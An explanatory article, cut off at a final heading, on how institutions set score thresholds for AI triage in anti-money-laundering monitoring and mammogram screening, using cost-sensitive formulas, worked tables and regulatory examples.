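# Setting the threshold for AI triage when the institution pays for a missed item

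## What does the threshold do when AI sorts items for human review?

Triage means sorting cases so that limited attention goes to the ones that seem to need it. Banks triage payments, law firms triage the documents in a lawsuit, and government offices triage applications. Software often does the first sort by giving each item a numerical score for how likely it is to be the kind the institution is looking for. Items that score at or above a chosen value, called the threshold, are flagged and go to a person. Items below it usually get no human attention.

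The threshold is separate from the scoring system, so an organisation can move it without retraining anything. Moving it changes both how many of the target items the organisation finds and how many harmless ones its staff have to read.

### One payment, two thresholds

Suppose a small building firm sends $8,200 to a company it has never paid before. The bank's monitoring system compares the payment with the firm's history and with patterns from past cases, and gives the payment a score of 0.07. It then compares the score with the threshold.

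If the threshold is 0.10, the payment goes through without anyone reviewing or clearing it, and it stays in the bank's records with all the others.

If the threshold is 0.02, the same payment with the same score joins a queue. A reviewer opens it, finds out who the recipient is and decides what to do. The reviewer may be an analyst, investigator, lawyer or official. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on using large language models (LLMs) in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, gives the analyst three options: treat the alert as benign, keep monitoring the customer, or escalate the alert into a case for deeper investigation and perhaps a report to the authorities. In the paper's model, the alert includes the score and the threshold that triggered it, so a reviewer may know how sure the system was before reading anything else. A confidence display is any presentation of a score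 to the reviewer, whether as a number, a colour, a band or words.

The reviewer can correct false alarms but not missed items. If the $8,200 payment turns out to have been for roof tiles, the reviewer closes the alert and the bank has lost some staff time. If the payment was laundered money and the threshold was 0.10, the reviewer never sees it. There is a "human in the loop", as organisations like to put it, only for payments above the threshold. For a payment below it, the only human decision that affected the outcome was the choice of threshold, made by someone who had never seen the payment.

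### The basic terms and a worked example

A positive is an item of the kind sought, whether or not the system flags it. A false alarm (or false positive) is a flagged item that is not a positive. A miss (or false negative) is a positive that the system did not flag or that a reviewer dismissed.

Take an invented organisation that screens 100,000 items a year, of which 500 are positives. Prevalence, the share of all items that are positives, is 0.5%. Here is what the system does at four different thresholds:

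| Threshold | Items flagged | Positives flagged | Positives not flagged | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 500 | 350 | 150 | 150 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 550 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 490 | 10 | 1,510 | 98% | 24.5% |
| 0.001 | 6,000 | 498 | 2 | 5,502 | 99.6% | 8.3% |

Recall is the share of all positives that the system flags. At a threshold of 0.10, it is 450 out of 500, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positives. At the same threshold, it is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall, because every item already flagged stays flagged. It usually reduces precision, because the newly flagged items have lower scores than the old ones.

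As the threshold falls, it takes more extra reviews to catch each extra positive. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.02 adds 1,000 reviews and catches 40 more positives. Lowering it again to 0.001 adds another 4,000 reviews and catches eight more. Whether those eight justify 4,000 reviews depends on the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, which the table doesn't include.

The scores in this example are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, so about 10% of the items that score 0.10 are positives. Subtracting one row of the table from another gives a rough check. Between 0.10 and 0.50 there are 500 items, of which 100 (20%) are positives, and between 0.02 and 0.10 there are 1,000 items, of which 40 (4%) are positives. The building firm's payment scored 0.07, and if the bank's scores are calibrated, about seven in every hundred payments like it are worth catching. Many systems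 produce scores that are not calibrated. Those scores may still put items in a sensible order, but a 0.10 could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and nobody can tell which without checking scores against outcomes.

Calibration does not prevent misses. In the example, a threshold of 0.50 flags every item that is more likely than not to be positive, but leaves 150 of the 500 positives unflagged. The scores for those 150 were correct for items of their type, most of which are harmless. The organisation misses 30% of the positives purely because of where it set the threshold.

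### Why accuracy is the wrong number

Accuracy is the share of all items, positive and negative, that the system classifies correctly. It is nearly useless at low prevalence, although most people would ask for it first. A system that flags nothing classifies 99,500 of the 100,000 items correctly, so it is 99.5% accurate. The threshold of 0.10 finds 90% of the positives, but it produces 550 false alarms and misses 50 positives. Those 600 errors give it an accuracy of 99.4%, which is lower than that of the system that flags nothing.

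At a threshold of 0.001, accuracy drops to about 94.5%, but the AI misses only two positives. Of the four thresholds in the table, 0.50 has the highest accuracy, at 99.7%, but the lowest recall.

Google's machine-learning course makes the same point with a prevalence of 1%, where a model that always predicts "negative" scores 99% accuracy "despite being useless". The course recommends optimising for a different measure when one class is rare or when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Both conditions usually hold in the screening described here. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, and harmless items are so numerous that they largely determine the score. A buyer therefore can't infer recall from a vendor's promise of 99.5% accuracy at this prevalence.

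### What the organisation can see

Precision is fairly easy to measure because reviewers produce the data as they work. At a threshold of 0.10, they review 1,000 flagged items and, if they judge well, confirm 450 as positive. Recall is much harder to measure because the organisation also needs to know about the 50 positives among the 99,000 items that nobody opened, roughly one in every 2,000. The direct remedy is below-threshold sampling, in which reviewers examine a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many positives the system is missing. The sample has to be large because positives are so rare among these items.

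An organisation that monitors only its review queue can therefore overestimate how well triage is working. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 halves the workload and raises precision from 45% to 70%. Both changes appear in the monthly figures, but the 100 additional misses don't.

Reviewers also miss positives, which lowers combined recall, the share of all positives that the system flags and the reviewer also recognises. Suppose the organisation sets the threshold at 0.02 and its reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of the positives that reach them. The system flags 490 of the 500 positives and the reviewers dismiss 49 of those, leaving 441, so combined recall is 88.2%. That is lower than the 90% the organisation would get at a threshold of 0.10 with reviewers who never erred. Displaying the system's confidence score may add to these errors, because a reviewer who sees a low score may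 trust it and close a case that deserved more work. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough.

### Who bears the harm of a miss

If screening software gives a mammogram a score below the threshold and no radiologist looks at it closely, a woman's cancer can go untreated for another year. This is an individual risk because the miss harms one identifiable person.

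Institutional risk is an organisation's exposure to penalties, litigation or loss of legitimacy because of something it missed. For example, a company in a lawsuit must hand over all relevant documents, but its software scores an important email so low that the lawyers never see it. If the email surfaces later, the company may face a court penalty and further litigation, and the judge may stop believing its assurances.

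Many real misses harm both the institution and the person affected. The hospital in the mammogram case may well end up in court. A bank that fails to flag a transfer to a fraudster risks action by its regulator, and its customer loses the money. *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes a programme that helps victims of cyber-enabled fraud recover stolen funds. The programme received 392 referrals that year, 320 of them on behalf of individuals. Victims and their banks reported more than $362.6 million in losses, of which FinCEN's partners froze about half and returned $95.5 million. These figures exclude fraud that nobody noticed.

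### How bank monitoring leads to a suspicious activity report

US banks do this kind of triage under published rules, so readers can follow the whole process. The Bank Secrecy Act, first passed in 1970, requires financial firms to keep certain records, report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day and report suspicious activity. Firms report suspicious activity to FinCEN on a form called a suspicious activity report (SAR), which investigators can then search.

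The federal rule, set out in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000. A bank must file a report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that someone is trying to disguise its origin. The duty also covers transactions designed to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and transactions that make no apparent sense for the customer and that the bank cannot reasonably explain. The bank normally has 30 days to file, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect, and it may not tell the customer about the report. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, lists other firms with similar duties, including casinos, securities brokers and insurance companies.

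Banks also call the $5,000 figure a "threshold," but it is a dollar amount set by regulation that determines when the duty to report applies, while the score threshold is the bank's own choice and determines what its staff look at. The Treasury is considering raising the $5,000 figure, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of the US banking regulators. Its chapter on the subject, FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, divides the work into five parts:

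1. Identifying unusual activity, often through an automated alert.
2. Managing the alerts, which means investigating them.
3. Deciding whether to file a SAR.
4. Completing and filing it.
5. Watching for activity that continues afterwards.

A transaction with a low score occasionally reaches a reviewer because a cashier notices something odd or a subpoena arrives. At large banks, though, automated monitoring typically covers most accounts. Some systems apply fixed rules, while others compare a customer's activity with that customer's past or with a peer group.

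The FFIEC manual gives an example of a badly placed cut-off. A bank wants to catch structuring, the practice of breaking up cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 report, but sets its filter to trigger only when a customer's daily cash exceeds $10,000. People who structure often keep each transaction slightly under that amount, so the filter misses the behaviour it is meant to find, and reviewing the flagged items more carefully would not help. The manual tells management to document its thresholds, be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks, and test them periodically. It also calls for independent validation of the monitoring system.

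Lowering the cut-off flags many innocent customers, but an alert alone does not require the bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). FinCEN's 2025 guidance confirms that a transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR; the bank needs some reason to suspect evasion. Someone who sells a house or receives an inheritance may well trigger an alert, but under the FFIEC manual the 30-day filing period starts only after an appropriate review has found the activity suspicious.

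A positive is less clearly defined in a bank than in the invented example. The bank has to decide whether activity is suspicious enough to report, while law enforcement establishes whether a crime took place. FFIEC calls the bank's decision "an inherently subjective judgment". Two competent reviewers can disagree about the same customer, so a bank's recall and precision depend partly on whose judgement it treats as correct.

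The manual acknowledges that no bank can detect every illicit transaction and instructs examiners to focus on the bank's decision-making process. If a bank followed an established process, examiners should not criticize it for failing to file unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This leniency has limits, and FinCEN's civil penalties for all violations of the Act totaled over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

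The manual still advises banks to document decisions not to file, but newer FinCEN guidance says that the law doesn't require this and that a short statement will usually do if a bank chooses to write one. A dismissed alert may therefore now leave little record of why the reviewer dismissed it. A transaction below the threshold never reaches a reviewer, so there is no decision to record.

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, according to FinCEN. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) shows that ten firms submitted nearly half of the 2.75 million reports filed in 2019. These counts exclude alerts that reviewers closed because they thought them harmless. IRS Criminal Investigation traced 11.7% of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 to a filing under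 the Bank Secrecy Act, and about nine in ten of those began with a SAR.

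## How do the costs of misses and false alarms determine the threshold?

Once an organisation assigns a figure to the cost of a miss, it can calculate the threshold with a few lines of algebra from cost-sensitive classification, the part of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost.

### The standard rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a simple principle: take whichever action has the lower expected cost. Write p for the probability that an item is positive, C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging an item then costs something only if the item is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone costs something only if it is positive, so the expected cost of that is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

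(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.50. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.10, and at 99 times it is 0.01. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Elkan points out that a bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

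### When every flag costs a review

The standard rule assigns no cost to a correct flag. This works for a system that blocks payments automatically, where the main harm from flagging is the annoyance to honest customers. But the rule is a poor fit for triage, because a reviewer has to open every flagged item and is paid for that time whether or not the item is positive.

So let c be the cost of one review, C the cost of a miss, and r the probability that the reviewer recognises a positive. An unflagged item has an expected cost of p × C. A flagged item costs c for certain, plus p × (1 − r) × C for the chance that it is positive and the reviewer wrongly dismisses it. Flagging is cheaper when

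c + p × (1 − r) × C < p × C

which rearranges to

p > c / (r × C)

With reviews at $50, misses at $500 and a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 0.10. Putting the same figures into the standard rule gives 50/550, or about 0.091, because that calculation counts the cost of a review only when it ends in a false alarm. The institution pays for the review either way. Elkan warns about the same mistake in a well-known German credit dataset, whose cost table assigns a bank a cost of 1 for turning away a good borrower and 0 for turning away a bad one. The two entries should be equal, because the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases.

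*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost model from a 1922 paper on weather warnings, in which every warning costs the same whether or not the bad weather arrives. Its threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss from a miss, which is the review formula with r = 1. This matches the formula that uses C_FN if C_FN means the extra cost of a miss over a caught positive. Here a miss loses $500 and catching the positive costs $50, so C_FN is $450 and the threshold is 50/(50 + 450) = 0.10. Subtracting the $50 matters little when misses are expensive. At $50,000 a miss, it changes the threshold by about 0.1%.

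The reviewer's skill matters more. If r falls from 1 to 0.8 and a miss costs $2,500, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.025. Worse reviewers should see fewer items because each $50 review is less likely to catch a harmful one. Reviewers can also wrongly act against harmless customers. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds both kinds of reviewer error to the cost of a referral. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless items, and wrongly freezing an account costs $200. At $2,500 a miss, the threshold is about 0.031, compared with 0.022 if wrongful freezes cost nothing.

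Human review stops saving money once reviewers make too many errors. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a benchmark covering several fields, sending cases to people saved money only while the human error rate stayed below 18%. That figure depends on the benchmark's cost settings.

### What each extra positive costs

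This example uses the invented organisation again, with a perfect reviewer and a cost of $50 per review. Total cost is the cost of all reviews plus the cost of all misses.

| Threshold | Cost of reviews | Cost per extra positive found | Total cost if a miss costs $500 | Total cost if a miss costs $2,500 | Total cost if a miss costs $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | $25,000 | $71 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $7,525,000 |
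| 0.10 | $50,000 | $250 | **$75,000** | $175,000 | $2,550,000 |
| 0.02 | $100,000 | $1,250 | $105,000 | **$125,000** | $600,000 |
| 0.001 | $300,000 | $25,000 | $301,000 | $305,000 | **$400,000** |

The formula gives the cheapest threshold in each of the last three columns: 0.10 for a $500 miss, 0.02 for a $2,500 miss and 0.001 for a $50,000 miss.

The third column is probably the most useful one to show a manager. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 adds 500 reviews, which cost $25,000 and find 100 more positives, or $250 each. Each extra positive costs $1,250 in the next step, down to 0.02, and $25,000 in the last step, down to 0.001. If a miss costs $2,500, each of the eight positives found in the last step costs ten times what it saves. The average cost doesn't show this, because at a threshold of 0.001 the organisation spends $300,000 to find 498 positives, or about $602 each, which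 is well below the cost of a miss.

The $25,000 cost per positive found is an average over all items scored between 0.001 and 0.02. At a score of 0.001, finding one positive means reviewing 1,000 items, which costs $50,000. An organisation that puts the cost of a miss at $30,000 should therefore set its threshold at about 0.0017, which is below 0.02 but above 0.001.

Real screening data show the same flattening. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 Dutch radiologists scored mammograms for suspicion during their ordinary work, producing 40,829 records with 315 cancers. The programme recalled 2.33% of women for more tests. Recalling fewer women would have missed a substantial number of cancers, while recalling more would have found relatively few additional ones.

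### What breaks the rule

A threshold computed from costs can be wrong if the scores aren't true probabilities. Suppose a bank sets its threshold at 0.02 because a miss costs it $2,500, but only 0.2% of items that score 0.02 are really positive. The bank then pays $25,000 for each positive it finds near the threshold. In *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, a 2024 conference paper, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues trained a standard type of classifier on five security datasets and searched for the lowest-cost threshold when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. For calibrated scores, the standard rule gives 1/11, or about 0.09. The thresholds they found ranged from 0.13 to 0.42, which suggests that the scores didn't match the real frequencies.

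If the scores still rank items correctly, Elkan recommends testing cut-offs against real outcomes to find the best one. Flores and colleagues note that this is equivalent to recalibrating the scores and then applying the formula. Both methods require the organisation to know the outcomes of some items it would not normally have flagged.

**A change in prevalence.** Developers often train a model on equal numbers of positives and negatives because real positives are so scarce. Its scores are then far too high for ordinary use. Elkan proved a correction that works if positives and negatives each still look the way they did and only their proportions have changed. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the correction is

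new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

A score of 0.80 from a model trained on half positives has odds of 4 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.5%, those odds shrink to about 0.02 to 1, so the item has roughly a 2% chance of being positive. Smaller shifts in prevalence also matter. If prevalence in the invented organisation doubled to 1%, an item that scores 0.02 would have a 3.9% chance of being positive, and the right cut-off on the old scores would drop to about 0.01.

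If the organisation has only enough staff for 1,000 reviews a year, its threshold is 0.10 whatever a miss costs. The last item reviewed has a 10% chance of being positive and costs $50 to review, so stopping there makes sense only if a miss costs $500. If a miss costs $2,500, one more $50 review would save almost $250 on average, and the organisation should hire more reviewers.

A fixed quota also makes the implied cost of a miss depend on the volume of items. If the number of items doubles, with the same mix and the same staffing, the threshold rises to 0.50 and the implied cost of a miss drops from $500 to $100, although nobody decided that misses matter less. Within a quota, an organisation does best by reviewing the cases with the largest expected savings, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that returns then diminish as the quota grows. c also changes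 when reviewers are backed up. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that refer cases to human experts, treats the cost of a referral as varying with the state of the system.

The cost of a miss, C, sometimes differs from item to item. If a bank had to refund the building firm's full $8,200 payment if it turned out to be fraudulent, the threshold for that payment would be 50/8,200, or about 0.006, and its score of 0.07 would be more than high enough for a review. The formula also counts a hundred misses as costing a hundred times as much as one, but penalties and lawsuits often don't scale that way.

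More often, nobody knows C at all. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, argues that it is enough to know which error is more important to avoid. That seems too optimistic for triage, because all four thresholds in the table are consistent with misses being worse, yet they differ twelvefold in workload. A range for C is more useful. If managers can agree that a miss costs between $2,000 and $10,000, the threshold lies between 0.025 and 0.005.

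The range of thresholds considered can also change which system an organisation should buy. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, for deciding who should take a preventive drug. Doctors disagree about how high the risk should be before they prescribe it, and common answers range from 1.66% to 3%. One model scored worst across all possible thresholds but best within that range.

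It also helps to compare the losses from underestimating and overestimating the cost of a miss. In the table, an organisation that assumes a miss costs $500 when it actually costs $50,000 loses $2.15 million by choosing the wrong threshold. The opposite mistake loses $226,000. These amounts are specific to this example, but where a miss could plausibly be very expensive, setting the threshold too low usually costs less than setting it too high.

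### Working backwards from an existing threshold

Most organisations already have a threshold, and few of them got it from a formula. Rearranging the formula shows what cost they are acting on:

implied cost of a miss = c / (r × threshold)

If each review costs $50 and reviewers catch every problem they see, a threshold of 0.50 on a calibrated score means that the organisation treats a miss as costing $100. If its lawyers find that figure absurdly low, the threshold is too high. People often find it easier to judge whether a given cost is absurd than to come up with one themselves.

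*Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to radiologists, who don't work to a numerical threshold. As a radiologist becomes more lenient, each further cancer found takes more callbacks of healthy women. The trade-off at the point where radiologists stop shows how they value the two outcomes. For US screening, the paper adopts an earlier estimate that catching a cancer matters 162 times as much as sparing a healthy woman a callback. For European screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, Fan and colleagues derived a ratio of 111 from published callback and detection rates. Under the standard rule, these ratios mean calling a woman back once her chance of cancer passes about 0.6% in the US, or 0.9% in Europe.

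The method assumes that experienced radiologists already make the best trade-off, so it can't show that they are wrong. The estimates also depend on the statistical model and on how researchers decide who really had cancer. Still, the ratio can be used to judge software that removes mammograms from the queue. Fan and colleagues used the ratio of 162 to score a US system at several settings. The score was 0.850 with no cases removed. It fell to 0.835 when the AI removed 30% of cases, a drop within the margin of error, and to 0.793 at 50%. The score doesn't account for radiologists' time, so a small drop might be worth accepting.

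### What the common substitutes assume

Any threshold is the right one for some ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost. Many teams try to avoid the question of cost by choosing the threshold that maximises some standard measure, but that choice still implies a cost ratio, usually one they don't know. The table shows what each choice implies for the invented organisation, with $50 reviews and a perfect reviewer.

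| Measure | Threshold it leads to | Implied cost of a miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | $100 |
| F1 | between 0.35 and 0.50 | $100 to $143 |
| F2 | between 0.15 and 0.20 | $250 to $333 |
| Recall target of 90% | 0.10 | $500 |
| Recall target of 98% | 0.02 | $2,500 |
| Youden's J | 0.005 | $10,000 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated scores the best threshold is half of the highest F1 the system can reach. F1 can't exceed 1, so the best threshold can't exceed 0.50. In the example, a threshold of 0.50 gives an F1 of 0.70, so the best threshold is at least 0.35. This makes F1 a poor choice when misses are expensive enough to call for a lower threshold.

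Maximising F1 also makes the threshold depend on the other items in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. Maximising F1 means flagging it if it has the highest score in its batch, but not if it arrives with many items at 50%, even though the item and the cost of missing it are the same in both cases.

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, beta. A higher beta favours recall, and F2 (beta = 2) is a common choice. Extending Lipton's argument to F-beta gives a best threshold equal to the highest achievable F-beta divided by (1 + beta²), which for F2 is a fifth of the best score. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows more generally that maximising F-beta is the same as minimising cost for a particular pair of error costs. Those costs depend on the best achievable F-beta, which nobody knows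 in advance, so a team that picks F2 because "recall matters twice as much" has not set a cost ratio of two to one, or any other fixed ratio.

Across five datasets, Marwah and colleagues found that choosing the threshold by cost instead of F1 saved 49% on average when one type of error cost ten times as much as the other. That average includes cases where false alarms were the more expensive error, which produced the largest savings. When misses cost ten times as much as false alarms, which is closer to triage, the savings ranged from 10% to 53% and averaged about 33%.

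Youden's J, popular in medicine, is recall plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of negatives that the system leaves unflagged. It weights the two rates equally, but Smits shows that maximising it is equivalent to minimising total cost when prevalence sets the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. When 0.5% of items are positive, a miss counts as much as 199 false alarms, and the best threshold for calibrated scores is the prevalence, 0.005. If prevalence doubles, the relative cost of a miss roughly halves. Smits doubts that a doctor's view of a missed lung cancer changes with how common the disease is among the patients, and the same doubt applies to a bank's view of a missed launderer.

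A fixed recall target has a similar weakness. In the example, a 90% target implies that a miss costs $500, but if prevalence halved, the same target would imply about $950. Raising the target from 98% to 99.6%, only 1.6 percentage points, multiplies the implied cost by 20.

### Two thresholds for breast screening

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared a Youden threshold with one chosen by its results. The study used 114,229 screening mammograms taken at a single US institution from 2006 to 2023. Radiologists had already read all of them, and 864 women (0.76%) were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The researchers scored each mammogram with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates cancer risk, and simulated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the low-scoring ones.

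Youden's J put the threshold at 0.20. This threshold, which the abstract calls "mathematically optimal", is optimal only if a missed cancer counts as much as about 131 false alarms, the ratio J implies at this prevalence. A score of 0.20 here corresponds to a risk of about 0.7%, not 20%. Of the 5,629 mammograms that scored between 0.18 and 0.22, 37 showed a cancer within the year. That risk is close to the prevalence, as expected from Smits's result.

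| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms no radiologist reads | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologist also missed | 82 | 19 |
| Cancers lost because of the AI | 141 | 30 |
| Added misses if radiologists improve (see below) | 121 | 0 |

The fourth row is the one that matters for the threshold. At 0.20, the AI removes 223 cancers from the queue, but radiologists had missed 82 of them when they read every image. Sending those 82 images to the same radiologists would have taken reading time and found nothing, so the AI is responsible for losing the other 141. The formula includes r because a review prevents a miss only if the reviewer catches the positive.

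The last row depends on Bernstein and colleagues' assumption that radiologists, with fewer images to read and a higher share of cancers among them, would find 30% of the cancers they used to miss. They stress that this figure is hypothetical and the true rate unknown. At a threshold of 0.05, there are 129 such cancers among the remaining images, and finding 30% of them would more than make up for the 30 that the AI loses. If radiologists found only 10%, the lower threshold would add about 17 misses. They would need to find about 23% to break even.

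Bernstein and colleagues prefer to count outcomes because they consider ratios like Fan's 162 hard to define and justify. But their thresholds imply trade-offs too. At thresholds near 0.20, radiologists would read roughly 235 more images to catch one more cancer, and near 0.05, roughly 620 more. Choosing 0.05 therefore means accepting that catching one more cancer justifies over 600 more readings, even before counting the additional healthy women called back. These figures are rough because each is based on fewer than 25 cancers.

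The value of r also varies between items. Radiologists had caught 83% of all the cancers in the study and 90% of those that scored above 0.20, but only 64% of those between 0.05 and 0.20, the ones affected by the choice between the two thresholds. Cancers that the AI rates as unlikely seem to be harder for people to see too. An organisation therefore needs to put the detection rate for positives that score close to the threshold into the formula. If it uses its reviewers' overall rate, it will tend to set the threshold too low. Detection may fall further as reviewers work through a longer queue of harmless items.

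## What changes when the institution pays for a miss?

The review formula, c / (r × C), gives every miss the same cost, C, but penalties for poor monitoring aren't proportional to the number of misses. A bank that overlooks a single laundered payment will probably pay nothing for it, but if it overlooks hundreds, it may face a fine of many millions. The cost of one more miss therefore depends on how many others there are, what the bank knew and how it chose its threshold.

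### What regulators punish

FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) is a proposed rule for banks and other financial firms. Under it, a bank that has properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme would face enforcement only for "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out, not for "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. The Federal Reserve proposed the same focus in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The policy predates the rule, and Subject to Inquiry's *Old wine new bottles* (2026) quotes FinCEN's director promising in 2014 to act on "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures".

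This protection covers only the way a bank carries out its programme. FinCEN could still act against a bank whose programme was badly designed or out of date, and the choice of threshold is arguably part of the design. In FinCEN's example, a programme is not reasonably designed if the bank's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk and the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk. The same ten misses could therefore cost a bank nothing or a great deal, depending on whether the bank had already found the problem by sampling items below the threshold. Not knowing about a problem is only a partial defence, because examiners would also ask about resource problems that the bank "should know" about.

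The proposed rule would also require banks to document their risks, and examiners would check that banks allocate resources based on those risks. A bank that set its threshold at 0.10 only because it had staff for 1,000 reviews would find the choice hard to defend. Under the FFIEC manual, the compliance officer or senior management should generally approve changes to a monitoring system. So although a bank needn't record why it closed a particular alert, it should be able to show who chose the threshold and why.

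### An invented penalty

Suppose a supervisor takes 100 positives, perhaps payments that a criminal investigation has already traced to launderers, and counts how many the invented organisation missed. The organisation pays a $20 million penalty if it missed more than five, and nothing otherwise. Real penalties can be far larger, such as the $1.21 billion penalty that the US Treasury announced against Bank of America in October (Appel, 2026, *BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations*).

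Assume that the reviewers are perfect, so every miss comes from the threshold, and treat the 100 positives as independent draws. (This slightly overstates the role of luck when there are only 500 positives in a year.) If recall is R, the chance of finding exactly k misses is

(100 choose k) × (1 − R)^k × R^(100 − k)

Adding this up for k = 0 to 5 gives the chance of escaping the penalty.

| Threshold | Recall | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Cost of reviews | Total expected cost |
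| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 70% | almost 100% | $20,000,000 | $25,000 | $20,025,000 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 94% | $18,850,000 | $50,000 | $18,900,000 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 1.55% | $310,000 | $100,000 | $410,000 |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | close to zero | $70 | $300,000 | **$300,000** |

Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 adds $50,000 in review costs and cuts the expected penalty by about $18.5 million. Lowering it further to 0.001 adds $200,000 in review costs and cuts the expected penalty by about $310,000, so that step still saves money overall, but much less.

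The value of C in this table depends on recall. At 70% recall, one more miss in the year raises the expected penalty by less than a cent, because the organisation will pay the penalty anyway. The increase is about $143,000 at 90% recall and about $720,000 at 95%, where the organisation is right at the limit and one miss is most likely to change whether it pays. The increase falls to $137,000 at 98% and about $200 at 99.6%.

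Putting an average cost per miss into the formula doesn't work either, because that cost now depends on the threshold the organisation is trying to set. At a threshold of 0.10, the expected penalty averages $377,000 for each of the 50 misses, and the formula gives a new threshold of about 0.0001, far lower than necessary. At 0.001, the penalty averages $35 for each of the two misses, less than the price of a review, so an organisation following the formula would stop reviewing altogether.

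### Aiming for a recall target

The organisation can compare the total expected cost at different levels of recall, choose a target, and then find the highest threshold that meets it. The supervisor tolerates five misses in 100, but the target should be above 95% recall because an organisation with exactly 95% has a 38% chance of a penalty through bad luck in the draw. To bring that chance below 5%, it needs recall of about 97.4%.

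An organisation needs a wider margin when the supervisor checks fewer items. If the supervisor examined only 20 positives and penalised more than one miss, an organisation with 98% recall would be penalised about 6% of the time, up from 1.55%. The small check would also fail to penalise an organisation with 90% recall 39% of the time.

Lowering the threshold eventually costs more than it saves. At a threshold of 0.001, catching one more positive costs $50,000 and lowers the expected penalty by only about $200. The cheapest threshold is therefore between 0.001 and 0.02, although 0.001 is the cheapest of the four in the table. An organisation that a $20 million fine would bankrupt might reasonably choose a lower threshold, because expected cost gives no extra weight to bankruptcy.

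The assumption of perfect reviewers matters more here than it did with a fixed cost. A supervisor who counts unreported positives has no reason to distinguish between those missed by the software and those missed by a person. If reviewers dismiss one in ten of the positives they see, combined recall can't exceed 90% at any threshold. Even at a threshold of 0.001, the organisation would have about a 95% chance of a penalty, and it would do better to spend the money on improving its reviews.

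### Misses that surface together

Treating the 100 positives as independent draws is optimistic. Reviewers' lapses, such as those from tiredness or a misread name, tend to be scattered, but a scoring system makes the same mistake on every item of the same kind. If it gives low scores to payments from small building firms, every launderer who controls such a firm gets through and can keep using the same route. These misses also tend to be discovered together, because the bank still has the records and an investigator who finds one such payment can search for the others.

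Suppose the system has 99% recall in nine years out of ten, but 89% in the tenth, when criminals find a type of payment that it scores too low. Average recall is still 98%. But the chance of a penalty in any given year is now almost 10%, about six times what the table shows, and the expected penalty is about $1.95 million. Nearly all of that comes from the bad year, when a penalty is 97% likely.

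An organisation that relies on its average recall would not anticipate a cluster of similar misses, which a regulator is most likely to call systemic. The organisation needs to know its recall for each important type of item. A lower threshold may not help much if the system scores a whole type close to zero.

### Protecting the institution or the public

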